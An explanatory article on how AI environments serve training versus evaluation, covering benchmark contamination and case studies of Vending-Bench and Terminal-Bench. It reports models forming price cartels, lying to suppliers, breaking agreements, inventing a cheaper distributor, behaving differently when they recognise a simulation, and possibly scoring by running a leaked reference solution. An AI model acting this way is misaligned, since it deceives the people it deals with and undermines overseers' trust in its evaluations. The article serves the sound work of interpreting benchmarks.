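# Training Environments and Evaluation Environments: What Each Shows About an AI Model

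## Environments, tasks, graders and their uses

In artificial intelligence research, an environment is a simulated or sandboxed setting in which an AI model acts and receives a score. It may be a copy of a shopping website, a folder of code containing a bug, or a video game. Developers use environments to measure finished models and to train models by changing their weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. The same environment can serve both purposes. When a company reports that its model scored 80% on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), a reader cannot tell from the score whether the model first encountered the environment during the test or had already trained in it at length. These two cases support quite different conclusions about what the model can do.

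### From prompt to score

Barber and Denain interviewed builders of environments for the research group Epoch AI. They define an environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task sets a starting state and one objective, which the model receives as a written prompt. A grader is the program or model that scores the attempt. One environment, such as a mock spreadsheet program, might support hundreds of tasks.

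*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a program that lets people log in with an empty password field. A test of this kind would run roughly as follows. Software sets up an isolated copy of the faulty code and prompts the model to fix it. The model requests a file from the login folder, and the software returns the file's text. The model then requests an edit, runs some tests, reads the error messages and edits again. When it reports that it has finished, the grader runs two short test programs on the altered code, one for an empty password and one for a missing password. If the login rejects both, the attempt scores 1; otherwise it scores 0. The model's claim to have succeeded does not affect the score. Anthropic's full example adds other graders, including a language model that judges code quality against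 written criteria.

The harness is the software around the model in such a test. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and sets the number of attempts allowed. A language model only produces text, which the harness turns into actions. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic points out, and a new harness can raise or lower it even if the model's weights stay the same.

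Sources use these words differently. NVIDIA's documentation page *Environments* counts the tasks, the harness and the grader as parts of the environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment more narrowly, as a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A task adds the reward, the starting states and the condition for stopping. The narrower definition is more useful for reading scores because it separates a new task from a new environment. For example, developers commonly train a model on many faults in one software project and then test it on a different fault in the same project, which is a new task in the same environment.

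### One training step, with and without the update

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe how it works for coding models at the Chinese company Xiaomi. For each task the current model makes 16 separate attempts, which differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Tests grade each attempt as 1 or 0. The training program then computes an "advantage" for every attempt:

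advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at the login fault pass. The average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25. The program then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce what it wrote in the passing attempts and less likely to produce what it wrote in the failing ones. Dong and colleagues also give more credit to the tidier passing solutions. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks. In Xiaomi's largest runs, each update used 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 attempts.

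If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dong and colleagues discard such groups. The valuable tasks for training are therefore those that a model solves only some of the time, and these tasks also best separate strong models from weak ones in a test.

The same run becomes an evaluation if the developer leaves out the update. The same model makes 16 attempts in identical copies of the project, and 4 of them pass the same tests. The average score of 0.25, which served as the baseline for the update in training, is now the result, a pass rate of 25%. In NVIDIA's account, too, the grader's scores are used as metrics in an evaluation and as the reward in training. Someone who could watch only the prompts, the model's actions and the test results could not tell the two apart, because they differ in what the developer's computers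 do with the scores afterwards.

It is hard to tell from outward signs whether an environment is being used for training or evaluation. Xiaomi's researchers used three attempts per task for measurement and 16 for training, but evaluators also repeat attempts to reduce noise, so a large number of attempts does not prove that a model is being trained. Environments from a library built for training can also be used for evaluation. The documentation of Prime Intellect, which hosts a public collection of environments, includes a short program that runs a model through five tasks of a mathematics environment, twice each, and prints the scores. Sellers may not know how customers use their environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say which kind of training customers did with the company's environments.

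### Four uses of an environment

Most people take training in an environment to mean reinforcement learning, but a developer can also use an environment for supervised training. The developer collects attempts that the grader passed, often from a stronger model, and trains the new model to reproduce them. This needs only one good attempt per task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several with different scores. For anyone reading a benchmark result, supervised training counts as training just as much, and a developer that says it did no reinforcement learning in an environment could still have trained the model there this way.

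Selection use is less visible. The developer keeps the tasks out of training but uses the scores to choose between versions of the model or between training recipes. The reported score still tends to be too high, even though no attempt feeds into the weights. If ten versions of a model each have an even chance on every task, and each tries 100 tasks once, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average by luck alone. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, warned of this bias in research on video games, where it was common to test an agent at intervals during training and report on its best version. Their remedy is a second, independent test of the chosen version.

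In evaluation-only use, the developer runs the model and reports the score, which doesn't affect the model's weights or which version the developer chooses. Many readers probably assume that benchmark scores are produced this way.

A single project can combine several of these uses. *MintAct* (2026), a paper on agents that operate digital devices through what they see on screen, generated a set of artificial environments and used them for imitation of a stronger model, for reinforcement learning and for testing. The same language model served as judge in both training and testing. For the tests, *MintAct* held out whole groups of capabilities from all training. Readers can interpret the scores because the paper states how it divided the capabilities between training and testing, which they could not have worked out from the environments and scores alone.

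### Why the word suggests training

The word "environment" comes from reinforcement learning, along with that field's habits. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, into a standard test for learning programs. In each trial, an agent (the program that acts) played 5,000 rounds of a game while learning, then 500 more with learning switched off. Its score was the average over those 500 rounds. The researchers chose the method's settings on five games and tested it on 50 others, so that the settings were not tuned to the test games. But an agent still trained on each of the 50 games before it was scored on that game.

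It became the convention to train a model on a game and then show how well it learned by running it in that same game, as *ToyBox* (2018) describes. Machado and colleagues even proposed dropping the separate test phase and reporting the average score over the last rounds of training.

This had a rationale, though it looks like cheating to a reader who thinks of exams. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, explain that a benchmark in reinforcement learning tests a method for producing agents. The researcher does not necessarily care whether the agent plays Atari well. If two methods get the same amount of practice and one produces a better player, that is evidence for that method.

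A high score in the original Atari test is weak evidence about what the player has learned, because the test had no randomness and the same moves always led to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues showed how far memorisation could go with a program called the Brute, which follows the best sequence of moves it has found so far. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a celebrated learning agent of the period. They then changed the test so that at each step the console had a 25% chance of repeating the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. DQN still scored 3,123, but the Brute's score fell to 308.

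With language models, interest has shifted from the training method to the trained model. A model has usually been trained before it is tested, on enormous amounts of text and often in many environments, and the reader wants to know what this particular model can do. Researchers still use the word "environment" for both training and testing. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as interactive systems for both evaluating and training agents. Calling a benchmark an environment is therefore no evidence that anyone trained a model in it, though readers who learned the word from Atari research may naturally assume so.

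### How close training came to the test

When a developer has trained a model in environments, readers also need to know how close that training was to the test. Five degrees of closeness cover most cases.

| Contact between training and test | In the case of the login fault | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | The model never met the project, the test or any text about them | The model can do this work with abilities it gained elsewhere |
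| Web text about the benchmark | The training text included articles that describe the benchmark | Probably ability, with some possible help from knowing what the test looks like |
| Similar environments | The model practised on faults in other projects, with similar tools and graders | Trained skill at this kind of work, which may not reach far beyond it |
| Same environment, other tasks | The model practised on other faults in the same project | Command of this particular setting, including tasks that are new within it |
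| Same tasks | The model practised on this very fault | That the training took hold, and little about faults the model has not seen |

These degrees of exposure have very unequal effects. *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested small language models after feeding them extra text. On a benchmark that asks whether a text is positive or negative in tone, one model scored 29% without extra text, 39% with text on the same general topic, 41% with papers about the benchmark, and 95% with the test items, whether or not the answers were included. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was presumably failing at first to answer in the required form, and part of the early gain may come only from learning that form. On arithmetic problems, the background text raised the score from 4.9% to at most 5.4%, while the test items raised it to between 12% and 14%. These models read text and did not act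 in an environment, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over, but the large gains came from the test items. Researchers call exposure to a benchmark's own tasks or answers contamination.

The classic evidence on practice with other tasks in the same environment also comes from a game. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) argued that training and testing in the same environments reveals little about how well an agent generalises. They built CoinRun, a platform game with an almost unlimited supply of computer-generated levels, so that agents could train on some levels and be tested on others. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses a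 related design, in which agents train on the original Atari games and then play modified versions of 17 of them. Newer experiments, such as *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), examine whether language models carry their gains into environments where they did not train, an effect known as transfer.

Keeping the test tasks private prevents training on those tasks but not other kinds of contact. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which a model can reach a score without the ability the test is meant to measure, and concludes that a private test set closes only one. For instance, a medical benchmark may never leak but still be based on published case reports that were in the model's training data. Or the tasks may be new but follow a familiar pattern. Models that do well on freshly written word problems often fail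 when the names and numbers are changed. "No contact" is therefore a much stronger claim than "the test was private", and outsiders can rarely check it. The paper argues that for models with closed weights, the accurate entry for direct contamination is often "unknown".

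## Vending-Bench and the business training left out of Claude Opus 4.8

Outsiders can rarely find out what a closed model was trained on, but developers occasionally disclose it. Anthropic did so in May 2026, when its new model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned far less than Opus 4.7 in a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench. Anthropic explained that it had left out some training that Opus 4.7 had received. It did not say that Opus 4.7 had trained in Vending-Bench itself, which affects how to interpret that model's high score.

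### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model looks for suppliers, haggles with them by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version added suppliers who try to cheat, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average year-end balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, more than five times the highest model balance reported below.

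*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the harness keeps at most 69,000 tokens (word fragments) in the model's view, trimming the rest. A model that learns in March which wholesaler is honest must therefore write it down to know it in October, and the harness provides notes and reminders for this. The prompt warns that payments are final and that no user will help. It also sets a price of $100 per million tokens on the model's output.

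Suppose a wholesaler offers cola at $1.20 a can and customers will pay $2. The model can accept, bargain, write to another wholesaler, or falsely claim to have a better offer. If the lie brings the price down to 60 cents, the profit on each can rises from 80 cents to $1.40. The grader counts only the bank balance, so it scores this gain the same as an equal gain from sensible pricing or keeping the machine well stocked. A developer who used the balance as a training reward would reinforce whatever behaviour had earned the money, including lying.

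In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at one location and can email and trade with each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reproduces part of the Arena prompt, which tells each model to outperform its competitors and warns that after a year only the most profitable agents will keep operating and "the others will be shut down". An Arena balance depends on the opponents, so it is hard to compare with a balance from the single-player version.

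### How much a reported score proves

The inference to test is "the developer reports this benchmark, so the model trained in it". Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much an observation of this kind should change a reader's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | trained in Vending-Bench) / P(observation | did not train in it)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If an observation would be about equally common with or without the training, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change, however suspicious the observation looks. Suppose a reader starts out 10% confident that a particular model trained in Vending-Bench, or odds of 1 to 9. Every number in this table is invented for illustration.

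| Observation | Probability if the model trained in Vending-Bench | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports a score | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |
| The score is high | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| The model uses ruthless tactics | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |
| The model shows knowledge available only inside the simulation | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 82% |
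| The developer states that it trained the model there | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 97% |
| The developer states that it did not | 2% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.6% |

The low ratio for a reported score is easy to defend, because developers report benchmarks when customers care about the task or when rivals report them. Anthropic included Vending-Bench 2 among eight tests of professional work in its Opus 4.8 card, and published a result that made the new model look bad. Andon Labs also runs models itself and publishes their balances, whatever the developers report. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a later model, has no section on Vending-Bench, yet Opus 5 set a record when Andon Labs tested it. Reporting seems to have little connection with training in either direction.

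A high score is slightly stronger evidence that a model practiced in the simulation, since practice would presumably raise the score. But some model always holds the record, and general improvements in planning and bargaining also raise the balance. The evidence would be stronger if a model did much better on Vending-Bench than its results on other long tasks suggest.

The prompt may encourage ruthless tactics, since it sets profit as the goal and, in the Arena, includes a threat to shut down the losers. Models from different developers respond in similar ways. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed in the Arena, it proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Training that rewarded profit could produce such conduct, but so could any training that makes a model pursue a goal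 persistently. Commentary on the benchmark sometimes confuses the simulation with training. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes collusion and threats as strategies that work in "that training distribution", but a model's success with a strategy in a simulation does not make the simulation part of its training.

Together, the three weak observations multiply the odds by about 2.3 and raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 21%. That increase is too large, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent. Lying to suppliers is one way to reach a high balance, so a reader who counts the lies and the balance separately counts some of the evidence twice. A more suspicious reader who started at 50% would end at 70% on the same evidence. The remaining disagreement between the two readers would come almost entirely from their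 different starting estimates.

Inside knowledge of the simulation, by contrast, would be hard to explain without earlier contact. For example, a model might refuse to deal with one particular wholesaler before it has written to anyone or looked anything up, and that wholesaler might turn out to be the fraud. If the names stay the same from run to run, this would suggest earlier contact, but it would still not prove training in the simulation, since the model might have read someone's published account of a run. A plain statement from the developer avoids this ambiguity, provided that one trusts the developer. With the invented numbers, an admission multiplies the odds that the model was trained in the simulation by 300, while a denial divides them by 20, so a denial is weaker evidence than an admission but still strong.

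### What Anthropic disclosed

In the Opus 4.8 system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 "had training that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". The company found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's account, the new model did not repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it made less money because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve business ability without these side effects.

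This is good evidence that Opus 4.7 had practised skills that Vending-Bench rewards. Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, and it had no obvious reason to invent training that it then had to blame for dishonesty. But Anthropic doesn't name any environment. It gives the case as an example of how "different training environments" affect alignment, so the training probably used some kind of environment. That could have been a simulated shop much like Andon Labs', or negotiations with hostile agents and no shop. Most likely, Opus 4.7 practised in environments similar to Vending-Bench, though how similar is unknown, and it may have practised in Vending-Bench itself.

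The invented example can be extended to show how far the statement goes. Keep the 10% for training in Vending-Bench, and divide the remaining 90% into 30% for training only in similar business environments and 60% for neither. Suppose that a developer who had used only similar environments would publish a statement like Anthropic's with probability 30%. For a developer who had used Vending-Bench itself, put the probability at 20%, because such a developer might well have named the benchmark instead. A developer who had done neither would not publish it. The calculation is then:

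- Vending-Bench itself: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02
- similar environments only: 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09
- neither: 0.60 × 0 = 0

Dividing each result by their total, 0.11, gives 18% for Vending-Bench itself and 82% for similar environments only. The reader's confidence that the model had some business training rises from 40% to 100%, while confidence that it trained in Vending-Bench rises only from 10% to 18%. Different invented numbers would change the 18%, but the statement would still support the broad claim much more strongly than the specific one.

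Anthropic disclosed the business training with the next model, Opus 4.8, when explaining why that model's conduct and earnings had changed. Its public summary for Opus 4.7 refers to "substantial post-training" meant to produce an effective assistant, and to a mixture of public, private and synthetic data. The Opus 4.7 card describes the training data and process just as generally, and neither passage would alert a reader to training in business skills. If Opus 4.8 had done well, Anthropic would have had less to explain and might not have mentioned the business training. A developer's silence about another model is therefore not a sign that the model had no such training.

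Vending-Bench may also have influenced Opus 4.8 without serving as a training environment. Andon Labs had reported deceptive conduct by earlier Claude models in the simulation. If Anthropic dropped the business training partly because of those reports, then it used the benchmark to choose between training recipes, which is selection use. Selection normally raises a score, but here Anthropic would have been selecting for honesty, and the balance fell.

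Anthropic's experience with a real shop does not settle the question either. In Project Vend, a modified version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. By Anthropic's account, the shopkeeper lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. The shopkeeper was an earlier model than Opus 4.7, so how Anthropic prepared it does not show how Opus 4.7 was trained. Even if nobody had trained the shopkeeper to run a shop, Opus 4.7 would still have had business training.

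### Why the fall in earnings is not a clean experiment

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 seem at first to form a natural experiment, since Anthropic left some business training out of Opus 4.8 and the balance fell sharply. The figures below for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Anthropic's system cards. The balance for Opus 5 comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), and was reached in competition with GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

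| Model | Effort | Final balance | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Max | $10,937 | Single-player |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | $7,971 | Single-player |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Max | $2,992 | Single-player |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | High | $5,787 | Single-player |
| Claude Fable 5 | High (its best result) | $5,680 | Single-player |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | $11,182 | Against two other models |

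The apparent loss in earnings from removing the training depends heavily on the effort setting. Opus 4.8 earned 73% less than Opus 4.7 at Max effort and 27% less at High. The additional reasoning at Max raised Opus 4.7's balance by about $3,000 and lowered Opus 4.8's by about $2,800.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) hypothesizes that at Max, Opus 4.8 lost track of what it had learned because it reasoned so much. It produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High, and about five times as many as Opus 4.7 did at Max. Its working text therefore filled up sooner, and the harness had to condense it more than twice as often. The charge for output may also have hurt its results, if it covered reasoning. Missing some training in bargaining seems unlikely to make a model reason five times as long, so something else presumably changed between the two models.

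Opus 4.8 also had setbacks outside business. It did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, Andon Labs' test of drawing floor plans from photographs of apartments, which doesn't require handling scammers. But it improved on Opus 4.7 in several tests of office work. On AutomationBench, which places an agent in a simulated company and scores it on private tasks, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 scored 15.5%, up from 9.9% for Opus 4.7.

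Some of the failures Andon Labs recorded closely match the missing training. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, which had trained for robustness against adversarial agents. Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted. Other failures look more like forgetting. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run while accumulating a dozen overlapping notes. In the Arena, it priced cola well above its competitors and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, justifying this as "premium positioning". This pricing could reflect a lack of business training or just bad judgement.

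Five runs are also a small sample for a business in which one mistake can cost more than a typical year's earnings. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", and a loss of that size lowers a five-run average by about $1,800.

Removing the business training probably explains part of the fall. The gap of about $2,200 at High is a better guide to the size of this effect than the gap of about $7,900 at Max. To isolate the effect, Anthropic would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in the business training, then run both many times at the same effort. It may have made such comparisons when it traced the dishonesty to the training, but its explanation of the vending result includes no figures from them.

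Fable 5 shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as its most capable model so far. Although Fable 5 ranked first on Blueprint-Bench 2, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it trailed Opus 4.7 in the vending business at every effort level. Its balances stayed in about the same range whatever the setting. This fits the view that business training had given Opus 4.7 an advantage that general ability did not replace. But in its account of Fable 5's vending results, Anthropic does not state whether the model had received any business training, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

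Opus 5's record balance is even harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 card that it was working on better business training, and Opus 5 may have received that training. General improvement or the choice of opponents might also explain the balance.

### What the tactics show about the models

Anthropic's explanation links the business training to dishonesty, but each model's conduct is an imperfect sign of how Anthropic trained it. Andon Labs had seen Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and the restricted model Mythos Preview form price cartels, lie about paying refunds and use control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Most of this disappeared in Opus 4.8, which did not have the business training, but it still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation's rules allowed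 it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they broke the agreement.

Fable 5 went further, planning to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could control his prices, and making up a cheaper distributor while negotiating. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would still occur about one time in ten, so the result is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but even after Andon Labs adjusted for this, its rate of coordination was more than double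 that of Opus 4.8.

Opus 5 then used similar tactics and had the highest balance. According to TechFeed, summarising a TechCrunch report, it broke 11 agreements during the competition, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. It withdrew from one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week. Without being asked, it became a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

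The differences between models in the Arena are evidence of different dispositions, at least in a contest for profit. Every model in an Arena contest gets the same prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain why they behave differently. It does limit what the results show. It told the models to maximise profit, threatened them with shutdown in the Arena, and did not tell them to behave as they would in a real company, so a model that deceives there may not deceive elsewhere. Models could also win without deceit. GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5 without joining a cartel. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that it had earlier beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, though that account relies on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who cited Andon Labs.

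The models' awareness of the simulation weakens this evidence. Opus 4.8 often noted that it was in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. An agent that lies to simulated people may still be honest with real ones. Andon Labs' co-founder answers that models are unlike people playing a video game, because it is unclear whether models can reliably tell a simulation from reality in a way that limits what they do. This seems right, but it shows only that misconduct in a simulation could carry over into real business, not that it does.

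The excuse that "it's only a game" does not fit Fable 5's reasoning very well. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later pursued it under the label of market stabilisation. It also refused when Andon Labs tried to make it commit insurance fraud, even though the fraud would have had no real victim. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. A single refusal is weak evidence for this, and the company itself warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

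Good conduct is also harder to trust when a model knows it is in a simulation. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it usually reasoned about penalties that the simulation might contain. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often cited ethics and integrity. A model that behaves well to avoid a simulated penalty may behave differently in a real business where it expects none. Most alignment evaluations are affected by the broader problem of models recognising tests.

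This helps explain how Opus 5 could receive two such different reports within days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit, which covers a wide range of situations. Andon Labs tested it in one situation where deceit is profitable and found that it deceived. Both findings can be true because a model can behave well on average and still behave badly when competing for profit. Someone who plans to let Opus 5 negotiate purchases should probably give more weight to the vending result, which is closer to the intended use, though the simulation cannot measure how the model bargains when it believes the money is real.

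## Terminal-Bench, tool-use benchmarks and public libraries of environments

Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.7 is unusual. For most models, a reader who suspects training on a benchmark has only circumstantial evidence, such as the benchmark's availability online. Many benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2, a widely reported test of command-line work, are online in a form that a training program can use directly. This is almost no evidence that a particular developer trained on them, because every developer has the same access. Developers' technical reports are much better evidence, though they usually cover only part of the training.

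### What Terminal-Bench 2 tests

A terminal is the text window in which programmers type commands to a computer. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 as 89 hand-written tasks that each require a complete piece of work, such as compiling a program, configuring a system or training a model. Each task has an instruction, a container (an isolated computer system with the necessary files), a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists 20 of the tasks with their difficulty ratings. Modernising a COBOL program is rated easy, and repairing the memory management of the OCaml programming language is rated hard.

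The benchmark comes with its own harness, Terminus 2, which gives the model only a terminal. At each step the model reads the text on the screen and replies with an analysis, a plan and the keystrokes to send. After the model declares the task complete, the tests determine whether it passed.

Scores have risen quickly. In Pi and colleagues' comparison from February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 54% of the tasks. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4% on a revised version, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Training on similar tasks may explain part of the rise, but the test also changed. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, in which outside software had changed, time or memory limits were too tight, or the instructions did not match the tests. The harness also affects scores. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites a system, StateM, that reached 95.3% on version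 2.1 through work on the harness. For the official leaderboard, a member of the Terminal-Bench team runs each evaluation and verifies the result, which guards against errors in the test but does not show how the developer trained the model.

### What a ready-made wrapper proves

OpenEnv is a public library that gives very different environments the same few commands, so that a program written for one can also run another. OpenEnv's *TB2 Environment (Terminal-Bench 2)* documents a wrapper, a layer of code that makes the Terminal-Bench tasks available through these commands. A run goes as follows:

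1. The user's program sends "reset" with the name of a task. The wrapper fetches the task from the benchmark's public repository and returns the instruction.
2. The program gives the instruction to a model and sends the model's commands to the wrapper through "step". The wrapper executes each command and returns the output.
3. The program asks for an evaluation. The wrapper runs the task's tests and returns a reward of 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 if they do not.

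A training program and an evaluation program could make the same calls. OpenEnv's wrapper code contains nothing that changes a model, so any update to the weights would happen in the developer's own software.

The wrapper therefore shows that training on the 89 tasks would take little engineering work. This would be true even without the wrapper, because Harbor, the official software for running Terminal-Bench 2.0, can manage large numbers of attempts at once, and Pi and colleagues used it to generate training data from other tasks.

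The wrapper is almost no evidence of whether Google, for example, trained a model on Terminal-Bench (the likelihood ratio is about 1), because it would exist either way. Volunteers write such code for many reasons, and Barber and Denain note that Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. The evidence would be somewhat stronger if Google's own staff had written a wrapper for Google's training software, although they might have wanted it for evaluation.

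OpenEnv's wrapper also looks unsuitable for serious training without changes. It puts a task's entire folder where the model works, and in Terminal-Bench that folder normally includes the tests and the reference solution. A model could earn a reward of 1.0 by finding and running the solution script, and training would then reinforce that behavior. An evaluation that used the unmodified wrapper would have the same flaw.

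The labels in such libraries show what use contributors intended, but anyone who downloads the code can use it for something else. OpenEnv's catalogue presents the Terminal-Bench wrapper as a tool for "terminal-based agent evaluation" and lists 1,000 artificial tool-use environments "for large-scale agentic RL training". *Agent World Model* (2026) introduced these environments and reports training agents in them, then testing the agents on three separate benchmarks. OpenEnv describes its adapter for another benchmark, ThinkingBox, as "currently designed for evaluation only". Its interface also lets contributors sort tasks into named groups, for instance for training and testing, but developers can ignore these too. Similarly, the inclusion of *Terminal-Bench 2.0* in Inspect Evals, a library meant for evaluation, is no evidence that developers kept the benchmark's tasks out of training.

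A library is more informative when its owner also trains models. NVIDIA describes its library, NeMo Gym, as "battle-tested in production Nemotron training", Nemotron being its own family of models. Many entries name the benchmarks they are meant to improve. One set of multiple-choice questions is intended to "improve benchmarks like MMLU / GPQA / HLE", three well-known tests of knowledge. Another entry, with a tick in the "Train" column, is meant to improve performance in Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench harness. This is good evidence that NVIDIA builds training environments with particular benchmarks in mind. It is weaker evidence about any one Nemotron model, because NVIDIA's overview of the library does not list which environments were used for which models. A tick presumably means that the library can supply training tasks, and some entries with ticks may never have contributed to a released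 model.

Developers can also use Terminal-Bench to improve a system without training the model. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), researchers divided the 89 tasks into 36 for development and 53 for the final test. AI agents then used only the development tasks to try to improve the harness around GPT-5.5, whose weights stayed the same.

### The market for environments

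The market for environments gives a better reason to suspect training. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI laboratories and leading laboratories. One start-up employee estimated that requests for training environments exceeded requests for benchmarks by "perhaps 10-20x". If that ratio held across the market, 91% to 95% of the environments that laboratories commission would be for training.

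The 91% figure is one person's rough estimate, though Barber and Denain also conclude that reinforcement learning is the main use. It applies to environments that a laboratory pays someone to build. Terminal-Bench is free and was built as a benchmark, so 91% is not a good starting estimate of the chance that a developer trained on it.

Prices in this market suggest that deliberately training on the 89 tasks would make little sense. Most interviewees who gave a figure put the cost of a task at $200 to $2,000, so 89 new tasks would cost about $18,000 to $178,000, while contracts for environments often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The benchmark is also small by the standards of reinforcement learning, since a single update in Xiaomi's largest runs used 1,568 prompts. A laboratory that wants a model to work well in a terminal needs thousands of tasks, which it can buy or generate. Adding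 the 89 test tasks would mainly raise the Terminal-Bench score, and the laboratory would risk embarrassment if anyone found out. Training on similar tasks is therefore much more likely. Accidental exposure is also quite possible, because the tasks and their solutions are on a public website that a developer could collect along with other text.

Sellers offer environments either exclusively to one customer or to several laboratories. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much. Without one, a seller would need four or five customers to earn the same amount, so rival models may well have trained in the same environment. If that environment resembles a benchmark, training in it could raise several developers' scores without changing their ranking much. A developer that did not buy it would look worse by comparison, even if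 its model were equally good at unfamiliar work.

Sellers may not be able to clear this up, because they do not always know how customers use their products, and the use probably changes over time. But the founder who could not tell Barber and Denain which kind of training customers did was not suggesting that they only ran evaluations. Laboratories also build many environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and outside sellers would know even less about those.

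### What developers state in technical reports

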